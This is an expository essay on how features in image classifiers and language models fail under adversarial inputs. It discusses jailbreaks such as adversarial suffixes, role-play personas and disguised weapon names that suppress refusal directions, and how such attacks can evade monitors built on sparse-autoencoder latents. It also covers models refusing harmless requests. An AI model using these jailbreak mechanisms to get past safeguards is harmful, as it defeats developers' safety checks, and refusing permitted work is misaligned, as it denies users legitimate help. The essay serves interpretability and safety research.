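A researcher could vary cues and overlaps independently in artificial data. The images would have a robust property that determines the correct label, a faint pattern that the researcher can add or leave out, and many unrelated properties. In half of the training sets, the faint pattern would accompany one of the classes. In the other half, it would appear at random. The researcher would then train wide networks, whose directions can all be at right angles, and narrow ones, whose directions must overlap. If both explanations are right, the attacks should look like this:

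| | Wide network | Narrow network |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern accompanies a class | Attacks add or remove the pattern | Attacks also use unrelated properties |
| Pattern appears at random | Few or no attacks succeed | Attacks use unrelated properties |

Stevinson and colleagues' evidence task resembles the bottom row. Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that change which patterns predict the label, but they didn't measure or control overlaps. An experiment with all four combinations would show how much each mechanism contributes when both are available, though only for features the researcher had stipulated.

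In a trained image classifier, the researcher would have to work backwards from an attack. Suppose an attack raises the horse neuron's activation by 2. The researcher could find which features in the previous layer the attack changed, return them to their original values one at a time, and measure how much the neuron's activation falls. If a single texture accounts for 1.6 of the rise, and that texture predicts horses in ordinary photographs, the attack mostly exploited a brittle cue. If the rise comes from two hundred features that don't predict horses, the rise was mostly interference.

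This procedure needs a list of the features in the previous layer, which will usually come from a sparse autoencoder. A large dictionary might have one latent for the texture, while a smaller one might split the texture's effect among many latents with other labels. The same attack might then seem to exploit a brittle cue with one dictionary and interference with the other.

There may also be no sharp boundary between weak evidence and interference. Stevinson and colleagues found that image classifiers trained from different starting weights develop similar overlaps between classes, and that these overlaps reflect resemblance. The direction for "cat", for example, is closer to the one for "dog" than to those for less similar classes, so a trace of a dog will slightly raise the score for "cat". We could call this interference, since a dog is not a cat, but if the network has detected only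 something furry with four legs, a higher score for "cat" than for "truck" is reasonable. Whether the trace counts as evidence or interference depends on how well it predicts cats, and among which alternatives. A researcher can measure this for a given collection of images, but would still have to decide how weak a correlation can be before it stops counting as evidence.

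## What happens to language-model features under adversarial text and jailbreaks?

Suppose a language model has a feature for harmful requests, and its later layers produce a refusal when the feature is active enough. If the model answers a harmful request, the feature may not have activated (a miss), or it may have activated correctly but later layers gave more weight to something else in the text (an override). When the model refuses a harmless request, the cause may be a misfire, in which the feature activates although nothing harmful is there.

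In this invented example, *h* is the feature's activation and *p* is how strongly the rest of the text pushes later layers toward compliance. The model refuses if *h* − *p* is more than 1.

| Request | h | p | h − p | Reply | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, asked directly | 3 | 0 | 3 | Refusal | None |
| Harmful, disguised | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | Answer | Miss |
| Harmful, in a role-play | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | Answer | Override |
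| Harmless, violently worded | 2 | 0 | 2 | Refusal | Misfire |

A miss and an override look the same in the model's replies, because the model answers the request in both cases. Only misses and misfires concern the feature's proper domain. In an override, the feature responds as it should, so to fix it an engineer would have to change how later layers weigh the feature.

### Changing one token

People can also alter a text just to change a feature's activation, regardless of the model's output. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) did this to latents in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. Their texts were 5 to 30 tokens long and included harmful and harmless instructions, news headlines, and sentences with positive or negative sentiment. Each attack replaced one token or added one at the end, and an automated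 search chose the new token. The researchers added a short phrase about the text's topic, then read the latents at the last position.

The overlap between two texts here is the share of their most active latents that they have in common, so two texts that share 25 of their 100 most active latents have an overlap of 25%. In Gemma 2 9B, with harmful instructions as the starting texts, a single token could cut the overlap with the original text to roughly 20–30%. When the attack instead targeted an unrelated harmless text, one token nearly doubled the overlap with that text.

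Li and colleagues also selected five latents at a time and tried to switch them on or off. They succeeded with over 60% of the selected latents, and with about 90% when the aim was to switch them off. These rates partly reflect how they chose the latents, because in some tests they picked ones that were active on one of two texts and inactive on the other, so they already knew that each could change.

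The attack consistently failed only at switching on the latents with the lowest activation. Li and colleagues think most of these were dead latents. Gur-Arieh and colleagues activated many dead latents, but with prompts they constructed for the purpose, so changing one token of an existing sentence may not be enough.

When a language model replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap with the original fell by about 30%, but none of the selected latents switched on or off. Synonyms may mostly affect weakly active latents. That would explain both results, because the selected latents were the most and least active ones, and it would match what Huang and colleagues found with paraphrases. An adversarial token, by contrast, can silence even a strongly active latent. Interference may be the cause, but Li and colleagues didn't test for it.

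### Whether the property was still there

When altering a text switches off a latent, the latent has failed to detect its property only if that property is still present in the altered text. Li and colleagues assume a "ground-truth" concept map, *f*, that gives the strength of each concept in any text. Ideally, an autoencoder's latents would match these concepts almost one to one. The autoencoder fails if texts with nearly the same concepts activate very different latents, or if texts with very different concepts activate nearly the same latents.

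Nobody can compute *f*, so the researchers assume that small edits change meaning only a little. Let d_text be the number of single-token insertions, deletions and replacements that turn *x* into *x′*, and let d_concept be the distance between two sets of concepts. They assume that for some positive constants L₁ and L₂,

L₁ × d_text(x, x′) ≤ d_concept(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L₂ × d_text(x, x′).

A one-token edit can then change the concepts by at most L₂, which is a weak constraint unless L₂ is small. There are only finitely many texts of up to 30 tokens, so any map that never gives two of them the same concepts will satisfy the inequality for some choice of constants. That includes a map on which one token can reverse the meaning, as "not" often does. In a five-token headline, one replacement changes a fifth of the text. A good translation changes almost every token, so under the lower bound it must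 count as a large change of concepts unless L₁ is tiny.

The assumption therefore can't show that a particular latent's property survived a particular edit, because the attack may have replaced the word the latent represents.

The evidence is better for broad topics. Li and colleagues trained probes on the models' own activations to detect whether a text was harmful, about business, positive in sentiment, or about the arts and humanities. Each probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. On 600 altered texts per probe, the rate at which probes missed their topic rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and by at most 2.3 for harmful instructions, so the activations still encoded the topic after the attack. But an altered text can still be about business when it is no longer about supermarkets, so a latent for supermarkets may have switched off correctly.

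The best candidates for misses come from a smaller test. The researchers chose latents with clear, consistent labels, took texts that strongly activated them, and switched the latents off by altering the texts. Here a reader can at least compare the altered text with the label.

### The model's feature or the autoencoder's latent

Li and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the autoencoder, because the probes suggest that the model still represents what the text is about. They conclude that latents may be unsuitable for monitoring a model unless someone can remove the unreliable signals.

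However, an autoencoder receives only the model's activations, so a latent can't change unless they do. The latent from earlier reads the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) with an offset of −2. In the state (3, 2, 5), its score before the offset is 3.4, so it is active. If an attack moves the state to (2.1, 0.8, 5), the score falls to 1.9 and the latent switches off. A probe that reads only the third number gets 5 both times. The probe and the latent are both accurate about the state, and judged by the autoencoder's training history, the latent has not malfunctioned.

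Whether the model has lost anything depends on what its later layers read. If they use the third number, it has lost nothing. If they use the same direction as the latent, their input has fallen from 3.4 to 1.9. That may still be enough for them to detect the property, in which case the latent's threshold makes a partial loss look complete.

The autoencoder for Llama 3, like those that Huang and colleagues studied, keeps only the highest-scoring latents, so a latent may also have stopped activating because other latents scored higher, even though its own score hadn't changed. The autoencoder would clearly be the cause in that case. This effect can't explain the Gemma 2 results, because each latent in those autoencoders has its own threshold.

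A researcher could test which part is at fault by putting the silenced latent's contribution back into the altered state and running the rest of the model. If the output returned to what it was for the original text, later layers had been missing something. Li and colleagues checked this more loosely by having the models describe the altered texts. The descriptions sometimes changed, but they rarely reflected the adversarial token. This is some evidence that the models still processed the texts correctly as a whole, but it doesn't show which part is at fault for individual latents.

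An attack may also act through activity that the latents don't capture. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) inserted sparse autoencoders into language models and found that adversarial text made for the ordinary model transferred less well to the modified one. The drop was larger when the autoencoder used fewer latents at a time. One explanation is that the adversarial text relied partly on activity that the autoencoder leaves out. If so, someone monitoring only the latents could miss part of a successful attack.

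### Harmfulness and refusal

Many studies of jailbreaks track directions in the model's activations rather than using a dictionary of latents. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) subtracted the average activations for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. Removing the resulting direction stopped models from refusing many harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. They also found that adversarial suffixes, strings that an attacker adds to a request, suppress this direction.

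This looks like a miss if the direction represents harm. *JailbreakLens* (2024) found that other jailbreaks shift a model's activations towards those for safe prompts, and similarly interprets the shift as serving "to deceive the LLM". But in ordinary use, the requests a model recognises as harmful are mostly the ones it refuses. A direction that separates them from other requests could therefore represent either harm or refusal, the same ambiguity as with the frog's fly detector.

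Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked at harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, using Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models with seven or eight billion parameters. At the last token of the user's request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the markers that separate the request from the reply, the activations grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse.

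The researchers then took a direction from each position and tested the effect of adding it. They asked a model whether a harmless request could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although the same direction makes the model refuse when it is given the request normally. Later layers therefore use the two directions differently, which would be hard to explain if both simply meant "harmful". A consumer-based account requires this kind of evidence.

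Zhao and colleagues used a separate measure of harmfulness to examine successful jailbreaks. For each request, they calculated whether its activations were closer, on average across the model's layers, to those of typical harmful requests or typical harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of successful jailbreaks that still counted as harmful on this measure.

| Type of jailbreak | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
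|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Ready-made template around the request | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.6 | 65.0 | 75.0 |

If we trust the measure, these are the overrides, and the remaining jailbreaks are misses. Nearly all the successful suffixes were overrides. Misses made up 58% of the successful persuasion attacks on Llama 2 but only 25% on Qwen2. We can't infer which failure occurred from the type of attack alone, since templates produced only overrides in two models and many misses in the third.

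Some of these apparent misses may be errors in the measure rather than in the model. Zhao and colleagues report that the measure can fail on requests unlike the examples they used to build it. They also chose zero as the threshold for convenience, and say that the best threshold may be different.

### Harm recognised but not refused

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) looked more closely at overrides in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, placed both in the same role-play, and compared models' activations with and without the role-play.

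Let **r** be the average difference between harmful and harmless requests when a user asks them plainly, and **d** the same difference in the role-play. To see how much of the original difference survives, the researchers calculate

(**d** · **r**) / (**r** · **r**).

The score is 1 if the role-play leaves the difference along **r** unchanged, and 0 if none of it remains. Suppose that at the request, **r** is (4, 0) and **d** is (3.6, 1). The score there is 14.4 / 16, or 0.9. If **r** is (0, 5) and **d** is (1, 1) just before the reply, the score there is 5 / 25, or 0.2.

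Successful role-plays followed this general pattern in three model families. The difference stayed strong at the request but weakened at the start of the reply, and it weakened more when the model stopped refusing than when it still refused. Reversing selected changes there restored refusals, so the weakening isn't just a side effect of the model complying.

This fits an override, but a preserved difference doesn't prove that a feature for harm still fired. Suppose such a feature averages 5 on harmful requests and 1 on harmless ones, and fires above 3. If the role-play lowers both averages by 3, they become 2 and −2. The difference is still 4, but the feature now misses the average harmful request. Zhao and colleagues' measure is better on this point because it compares each request with fixed reference points.

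Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, also found an override in Llama 3.1 8B, where attackers' prompts that gave the model a persona to play activated the harmfulness direction but suppressed the refusal direction. Averaged over the first 32 tokens of the reply, both directions were strongly active, even though the model was continuing with its answer. They suggest that the refusal signal came too late to change the course of the reply.

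They used this finding to train models so that the harmfulness and refusal directions would activate together, both in the request and in the reply. The average success rate of several attacks fell to less than a quarter of its original value in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. We should expect such a drop if many jailbreaks exploit a gap between recognising harm and refusing. But the training also rewarded explicit refusals of harmful requests, so linking the two directions may not explain the whole drop.

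*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes a small Qwen 2.5 model in which information about harm was easy to read during an attack but hard to use. A monitor that read the harm representation identified every harmful request and raised no false alarms. Adding the harm direction during the reply restored refusals in 71–83% of harmful cases at best, but the model then also refused 40–50% of harmless requests. The direction may still represent harm despite this side effect. If later layers treat it as a sign of harm, adding it should make the model more likely to refuse any request.

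### Harm recognised too late

Some attacks leave the model with little sign of harm to override. Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction was inactive for requests that attackers had reworded or hidden in code. Judged by what the user was asking for, these are failures to detect harm. Once the model was writing its reply, the direction became strongly active for the reworded requests and moderately active for the ones in code.

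Lindsey and colleagues traced a similar sequence in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a request that disguised the name of a weapon. When a user asks directly how to make the weapon, features for the weapon and features for making one together activate features for harmful requests, and the model refuses. With the disguised request, the model began to comply and refused only after its first sentence.

At first, there was almost nothing to activate the harmful-request features. The model wrote out the weapon's name by processing parts of the disguise separately, and the tracing found no representation of the whole word before the model wrote it. Even after the name had appeared in the reply, two features that seemed related to harm or refusal were only about 30% and 10% as active as they were for the direct request.

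Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model now represented the topic but hadn't connected it with the user's request for instructions. To test this, they intervened at that point by artificially activating a feature for making the weapon. The harmful-request features became active, and the model could refuse immediately. Activating more general features for the weapon never made refusal the most likely reply.

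The model then began its answer by restating the request in its own words. Features for making the weapon rose to about 80% of their level for the direct request, and harmful-request features also became active. The model still finished the sentence before refusing, which the researchers think was due to pressure to keep the text grammatical and consistent. The same features therefore failed to respond to the harmful request at first and responded to it later, but the rest of the model briefly overrode them.

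The harmful-request features were inactive early on because earlier parts of the model hadn't given them the information they needed, not necessarily because the features were faulty. A snake detector that misses a snake resembling a piece of wood also lacks the information it needs. To prevent the model's miss, an engineer would have to improve how the model combines the clues.

We also need a reason to think that disguised requests belong to these features' proper domain, and training history may supply one. Lindsey and colleagues found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pre-training data. They suggest that pre-training produces features for many particular kinds of harm, and that fine-tuning then connects these to general features for harmful requests. If fine-tuning favoured the general features because they led the model to refuse harmful requests, then their proper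 domain includes harmful requests that are disguised. But if the harmful requests used in fine-tuning were all openly harmful, the training history is equally consistent with a proper domain of only openly harmful requests. On that reading, the features would be correct not to activate on disguised ones.

Lindsey and colleagues' tracing method could explain only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they selected their cases from those. The method also shows which active features contributed to an output, but it shows much less about why an inactive feature stayed inactive, which is a serious gap when studying misses.

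### Harmless requests that a model refuses

Misfires should be easiest to find among harmless requests that a model refuses. Zhao and colleagues collected such requests, many of which use words like "kill" in an innocent sense. Their harmfulness measure classed 100% of them as harmless in Llama 2, 78.5% in Llama 3 and 91.6% in Qwen2. Most of these refusals therefore don't seem to come from a misfire of the harmfulness representation. Something in the request, perhaps just the alarming word, activated refusal without activating that representation.

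In preliminary work that followed the study of the disguised weapon, Chen and Lindsey (2025, *Circuits Updates*) describe a better candidate for a misfire in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered a safety question about how to detect the weapon, but refused the same question when the weapon's name was spelled unusually. Its refusal wrongly implied that the user had asked how to make the weapon.

For a harmful request with the same spelling, the researchers found that features for the weapon led directly to features for harmful requests, apparently without involving any features for making the weapon. This explains why changing the request to one about detection made no difference. But the weapon feature they examined was more active on a plainly worded question about detection, which the model answered, so that feature can't have caused the refusal by itself. Much of the remaining influence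 came from activity that their dictionary of features couldn't explain.

Chen and Lindsey speculate that the odd spelling resembles jailbreaks that the model learned to refuse in training, though they found no direct evidence of this. If they are right, the features may represent requests that look like attempts to get around the model's training. In that case, the features fired correctly on the oddly spelled safety question, even though the refusal was unhelpful. If the features instead represent harmful requests, they misfired on that question.

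The same work shows how easily a poor label can make a feature appear to misfire. In one collection of text, the examples that activated a feature most strongly all seemed to be about making bombs. Chen and Lindsey wrote more varied prompts and found that the feature responded just as strongly to an emoji and to usernames and code containing the word "bomb". Someone who kept the bomb-making label would count these responses as errors. As with neuron 221 in BERT, the collection was too narrow to show what activates the feature.

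### What a refusal feature is supposed to respond to

When a jailbreak overrides a harmfulness feature, a refusal feature often stays inactive. Whether this is a miss depends on what the refusal feature represents. If it represents "this request should be refused", it has missed a request that should have activated it. If it represents "the model is about to refuse", it is correctly inactive, because the model is about to answer. The feature may also work as an instruction to refuse, like the late latent that led Gemma 2 to write "hair". One jailbreak can therefore involve an override of one feature and a miss by another, so we have to specify the feature before classifying the jailbreak.

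When Zhao and colleagues asked models about harm, adding the refusal direction made the models say "No" without changing their judgement of the request. This supports the idea that the refusal feature is an instruction. On a consumer-based account, an instruction can still have a proper domain, as the "hair" latent did. If success means refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, the refusal feature should be active for every harmful request, and it is in error when a jailbreak leaves it inactive. Fine-tuning supports the same conclusion if it penalised the model for answering harmful requests.

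A model may also have several refusal features with different proper domains. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found many directions in the same model that could each produce refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unsafe, too vague, or beyond a model's abilities, and found that the directions differed between kinds. It also used sparse autoencoders and found a core of latents common to all kinds and others specific to one. When the model declines a vague request, a latent in the common core should activate, but a latent specific to unsafe requests should not.

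Chua and colleagues' reworded requests are the hardest case to classify. The harmfulness direction was inactive and the refusal direction was active, yet the model answered. The refusal direction was wrong if it represents what the model is about to do, but right if it represents what the model ought to do. In the second case, later layers overrode a correct representation that had formed without the harmfulness direction being active.

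## Can a misfire be recognised by the route that produced it?

In the reworded requests that Chua and colleagues studied, the refusal direction became active but the harmfulness direction did not. If the refusal direction usually becomes active because the model has detected harm, something else must have activated it here. We might suspect a misfire from this alone, before asking whether the requests were harmful.

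This suggests another standard, by which a feature fires properly when the features that normally activate it do so, and misfires when something else activates it. The standard depends on the mechanism rather than on a list of inputs, but to apply it we still have to look at the activations of earlier features.

Suppose an image classifier has a dog feature that reads an ear feature, a snout feature and a tail feature. It also picks up a little of a hundred features unrelated to dogs, because their directions overlap with its own. Its activation is

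a = max(0, ears + snout + tail + 0.1 × (u₁ + u₂ + ... + u₁₀₀) − 0.5).

A dog facing the camera activates the ear and snout features at strength 1 each, so the dog feature's activation is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. An attacker alters a photograph of a truck so that it activates each of the hundred unrelated features at strength 0.2. Together they contribute 0.1 × 100 × 0.2 = 2, and the dog feature's activation is again 1.5. To tell the two cases apart, we can set the ear and snout features to 0 and run the rest of the network. The dog feature's activation falls to 0 for the dog and stays at 1.5 for the truck.

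The attacker could also hide the difference. Gorton and Lewis point out that interference can build up from layer to layer. If the attack uses interference to activate the ear and snout features, the dog feature's immediate inputs will look normal, and we will find the problem only by tracing the route back another step. But if we trace every route back to the pixels, no two photographs will have exactly the same route. A researcher therefore has to choose how far back to look and which differences to ignore.

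### How synthetic images activate a unit

One way to find out what a unit in an image classifier responds to is to start with random noise and repeatedly change the image to raise the unit's activation. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether such images activate a unit in the same way as photographs do.

They first showed that the routes can be completely different. In the classifier Inception-V1, they took one unit that responds to feathers, with activation *F*, and another that responds to donuts, with activation *D*. They added a small detector whose output *E* is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. From these they built a new unit whose activation is, in effect,

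A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)),

where *k* is a very large number. On a photograph, the donut term is 0 and the unit responds only to feathers. On a synthetic image, the feather term is 0 and the unit responds only to donuts.

When they did this for every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, but the synthetic images no longer matched what the units responded to in photographs. A different method added units that do not activate on ordinary photographs. It made all 512 units in one layer of the classifier ResNet-50 produce nearly the same synthetic image, without changing the classifier's accuracy.

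If the strongest stimulus determined content, the new unit could count as a donut detector. The route-based standard more sensibly treats the unit's response to synthetic donuts as a misfire, because they activate it through a part of the network that photographs almost never use. However, the researchers built that part to make the unit respond to synthetic donuts, so the response is a success by their design. It is a misfire only if we have already decided that photographs are the inputs that matter.

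Geirhos and colleagues then looked at an unaltered Inception-V1. They chose ten classes at random and made ten synthetic images for each class's output unit. For pairs of images, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations in each layer, which is high if the same units tend to be the most active for both. Let *r*_same be the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, *r*_diff the average for photographs of different classes, and *r*_syn the average for a photograph and a synthetic image of the same class. Their measure of similarity is

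(r_syn − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff).

If the correlation were 0.50 between two photographs of cats, 0.30 between a cat and an airplane, and 0.34 between a cat and a synthetic cat, the similarity would be (0.34 − 0.30) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.2.

The actual similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that the activations for a synthetic cat were about as unlike those for a photograph of a cat as the activations for an airplane were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

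Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar image would give the same result as the synthetic images, which look nothing like photographs. They used photographs from two other collections, one of which shared no classes with the network's training data. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections still produced more similar activations than a photograph and a synthetic image did. This makes unfamiliarity alone a less likely explanation. But the researchers compared the unfamiliar photographs with one another, and two photographs of an unfamiliar animal could activate the same units without following the route of any familiar animal.

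The measure also gives only indirect evidence about routes. It covers every unit in a layer, and Inception-V1's largest layer has 802,816 values. A few hundred values that matter to the cat unit could be the same for a photograph and a synthetic image even if most of the others differed. Conversely, a unit can be active for both images but affect the output for only one. To find a route, a researcher has to intervene, as we did with the ear and snout features.

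### A pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive

Interventions can themselves create an unusual route. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studied activation patching, in which a researcher copies part of a network's state from its run on one input into its run on another and checks whether the output changes accordingly.

"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" shows how changing a network's hidden state can produce the expected output by a route the network doesn't normally use. Its example is a network that outputs the number it receives. For an input *x*, the three hidden units (*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. The signal seems to travel through *h*₃, since *h*₁ has no effect on the output and *h*₂ is always 0. Suppose the input is 1, so the state is (1, 0, 1), and we want the network to behave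 as if the input were 5, which gives the state (5, 0, 5). Copying *h*₃ from the second state into the first produces (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5. Copying only the part of the state along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) produces (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. In this case, the difference in *h*₁, which can't affect the output by itself, has moved *h*₂ to a value it never has on any input.

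Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They gave it sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to", where the right continuation is "Anna". They then looked for a direction that encodes the order of the names, using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that copying the state along it changes the output in a chosen way. They searched the hidden neurons of one layer and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each intervention removed. A figure above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

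| What the researchers copied | Hidden neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its causally disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three interventions have much the same effect. Among the hidden neurons, copying the state along the learned direction has a large effect, but copying the whole state slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues conclude that this direction only appears to encode the order of the names, and that copying along it activates a "dormant" pathway. They found an even more effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the existence of such a direction is weak evidence that training gave the layer any role in the task.

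### Whether the pathway is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard such effects as facts about how a network represents things, which a good method should discover. They also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. Copying along the directions found among hidden neurons changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time, although the model normally gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that the search failed to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that removing about half of a preference is a lot for one component, since three such components would be enough to change the answer.

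Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for an illusion would count the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider sound as an illusion. In the small network, the output depends on the state only through the direction (0, 2, 1). The direction of *h*₃ is (0, 0, 1), and removing the part of it that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along this shortened direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so four fifths of the effect is lost.

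This result depends on leaving the direction shorter than length 1. Copying along a direction normally requires length 1, and if we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the output is 5 again. Rescaling removes the loss in this network, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the loss larger. *h*₃ then passes the test, but so does the supposedly illusory direction, because removing the ineffective part of (0.71, 0.71, 0) leaves a multiple of the same (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6, so it does better than *h*₃. With or without rescaling, Wu and colleagues are right that the test doesn't pick out *h*₃ as the sound direction in this network. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where later layers can read many directions.

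Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a good definition of the true explanation of a network's behaviour. Perhaps the layer in GPT-2 contains two signals about the order of the names that normally cancel, and the intervention changes only one. They also show that we can describe the small network with different axes, on which the "illusory" direction, rather than *h*₃, carries the whole signal. The numbers and the output are the same under both descriptions, so the network has a normal route only relative to a choice of axes.

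For GPT-2, they defend the usual division into layers and other components because researchers have found that these do different kinds of work. They also expect to find such a direction in any layer of this kind between two parts of a network that communicate about a feature. Some of these layers might contain signals that cancel, but it would be surprising if all of them did. This seems a good reason to doubt most such directions, though it can't show whether any particular one is an illusion.

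### Comparing a part with the whole

More recent work avoids some of this dispute by measuring what the network does without a trained direction. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare the effects of copying a learned direction and copying the whole state at the same place. In one example, a small Qwen2.5 model judges a movie review, and they copy the state at one verb from a review with the opposite sentiment. Copying the whole state moves the answer 9% as far as replacing the entire review would, while copying only the learned direction moves it 86% as far.

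Much of the difference came from attention, the mechanism that sets how much information one position in the text takes from another. Little information flowed from the verb to the end of the text when the researchers copied the whole state, but copying along the learned direction increased that flow. When they held attention fixed, nearly all of the excess at the verb disappeared.

Tanyel and Ayvaz turned the comparison into a "route test". At each place, they copy the whole state, either alone or together with the state in one other part of the text, and use whichever gives the larger effect. They call the place off-route if this has no detectable effect in the expected direction, but the learned direction does and its effect is significantly larger. Of the 18,221 places they examined in six small models, 4,300 were off-route. The median effect there was 4% of the effect of replacing the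 whole input, but a tenth of the effects were above 43%.

Most of the excess disappeared when the researchers trained the direction to match the effect of copying the whole state, instead of training it to make the output follow the other input. A large effect from a learned direction is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that direction. This matters for any account that infers a feature's content from its effects, because a researcher may have amplified something the network never uses on ordinary inputs.

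The route test measures only what the network passes on in total, so it can't show whether signals cancel at an off-route place. Tanyel and Ayvaz say the test separates the question of where an intervention works from the question of which route the network takes on the inputs they tested, but doesn't settle which question to ask. Finding misfires requires knowing the network's own route for activations that inputs cause, which takes tracing methods like the one Lindsey and colleagues used on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

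Chen and Lindsey's oddly spelled requests are a difficult case for the route-based standard. The harmful-request features apparently became active without the usual input from features for making the weapon. When the request was harmful, their activation was correct despite the unusual route. If the same route also caused the refusal of the safety question, it produced both a correct activation and a misfire.

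### A picture and a written name

A feature can also have more than one normal route to activation. Suppose a network learns to match images with their captions, and its dog feature responds both to dogs and to the written word "dog". The network is then used to name animals. When shown a horse with a paper label reading "dog", it answers "dog".

The written word "dog" could have been a normal route to activating the feature in training, so we can't call it the wrong route just because the feature responded to letters instead of ears and a snout. Suppose 1,000 training images contained the word, on kennels, tins of food and so on. If 800 of their captions mentioned dogs, training would have favoured the response to the word, even if only 300 of the images showed a dog. The response would then be right 80% of the time for predicting that a caption mentions dogs, and 30% of the time for identifying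 a dog in the image.

Whether the feature has misfired depends on what we want the network to do.

| Task | Dog without a label | Horse with a "dog" label |
|---|---|---|
| Name the animal | Correct | Misfire |
| Find images to do with dogs | Correct | Probably correct |
| Find images containing the word "dog" | Misfire | Correct |

In the last task, seeing an actual dog is the wrong route. The two routes are the same in every row, so nothing in the routes themselves can make one of them wrong.

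One could reply that the feature represents the general topic of dogs, which both a picture and a word can indicate. People also think of dogs when they read the word, without believing that a dog is present. On this view the feature is correct in every row, and any error comes from a later layer that treats an image about dogs as an image containing a dog. This is plausible for a network trained on captions. But we reached this view by considering what the feature is useful for, after the routes did not settle the question.

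### Rare routes and familiar mistakes

If "normal" means common in training, the standard will also misclassify rare routes that work. For example, the dog feature might fire 1,000 times on ordinary photographs, as follows.

| Photograph | Route | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Dog from the front | Ears and snout | 930 |
| Fox from the front | Ears and snout | 50 |
| Dog from behind | Tail | 20 |

Only 2% of these activations come through the tail feature. If we count that route as abnormal, we call 20 correct activations misfires and miss all 50 errors, because foxes activate the dog feature the same way dogs do.

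Geirhos and colleagues recognise a similar limit in their own check. They imagine a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass, so that a supposed cow unit responds to grass. A synthetic image of a cow on grass would pass their check without revealing this. Claude 3.5 Haiku's invented answer about Andrej Karpathy may be another misfire that the route does not reveal, since the known-answer features seem to have become active by the same route as for Michael Jordan.

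We could count a route as normal only if it led to successes in training. Geirhos and colleagues did something like this when they left misclassified photographs out of their comparison. The tail route would then count as normal, however rare it was. But this test requires a standard of success, which has to come from the labels, the loss or the task. It also wouldn't identify the foxes as misfires, because the route through ears and snout succeeded 930 times.

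We could also define the normal route by the network's weights, which avoids counting how often anything occurs. The dog feature gives a weight of 1 to the tail feature and 0.1 to each unrelated feature, so we could accept the tail feature and reject the unrelated ones. For language models, Liu and Deng compare the direction that a latent reads with the direction for each word or part of a word, to find which of these should activate it. In Llama-3.1-8B, this found a clear group of such words for many latents in the earliest layers, but for almost none after the first third of the model. For later latents, a researcher would have to work through the layers between the input and the latent. A large weight also isn't necessarily a good one, since the weights on ears and snout make the dog feature respond to foxes.

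### What a route is still good for

Knowing the route helps us decide how far to trust an activation. In the example, 930 of the 980 activations through ears and snout were correct, or 95%, but that figure doesn't cover activations by other routes. If an attacker submits 20 altered photographs of trucks, the feature will have fired 40 times without the ears and snout, and only half of those activations will be correct. A monitor could send these 40 to a person for review. Some of that effort would be wasted on dogs seen from behind, but the monitor wouldn't have to treat every unusual route as an error. This is probably more useful than watching for the rise in active latents that some attacks cause, because that rise doesn't show which latents activated a particular feature.

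Routes also help an engineer decide what to repair. If foxes activate the dog feature through ears and snout, she needs to give the network a way to distinguish fox faces from dog faces. If the activation came from a hundred unrelated features, she should try to reduce the overlap between their directions. With the paper label, she could block the contribution from letters when the network names an animal and leave it in place when the network searches for images about dogs. In each case, she has already decided that the response is unwanted, and she uses the route to find where it came from.
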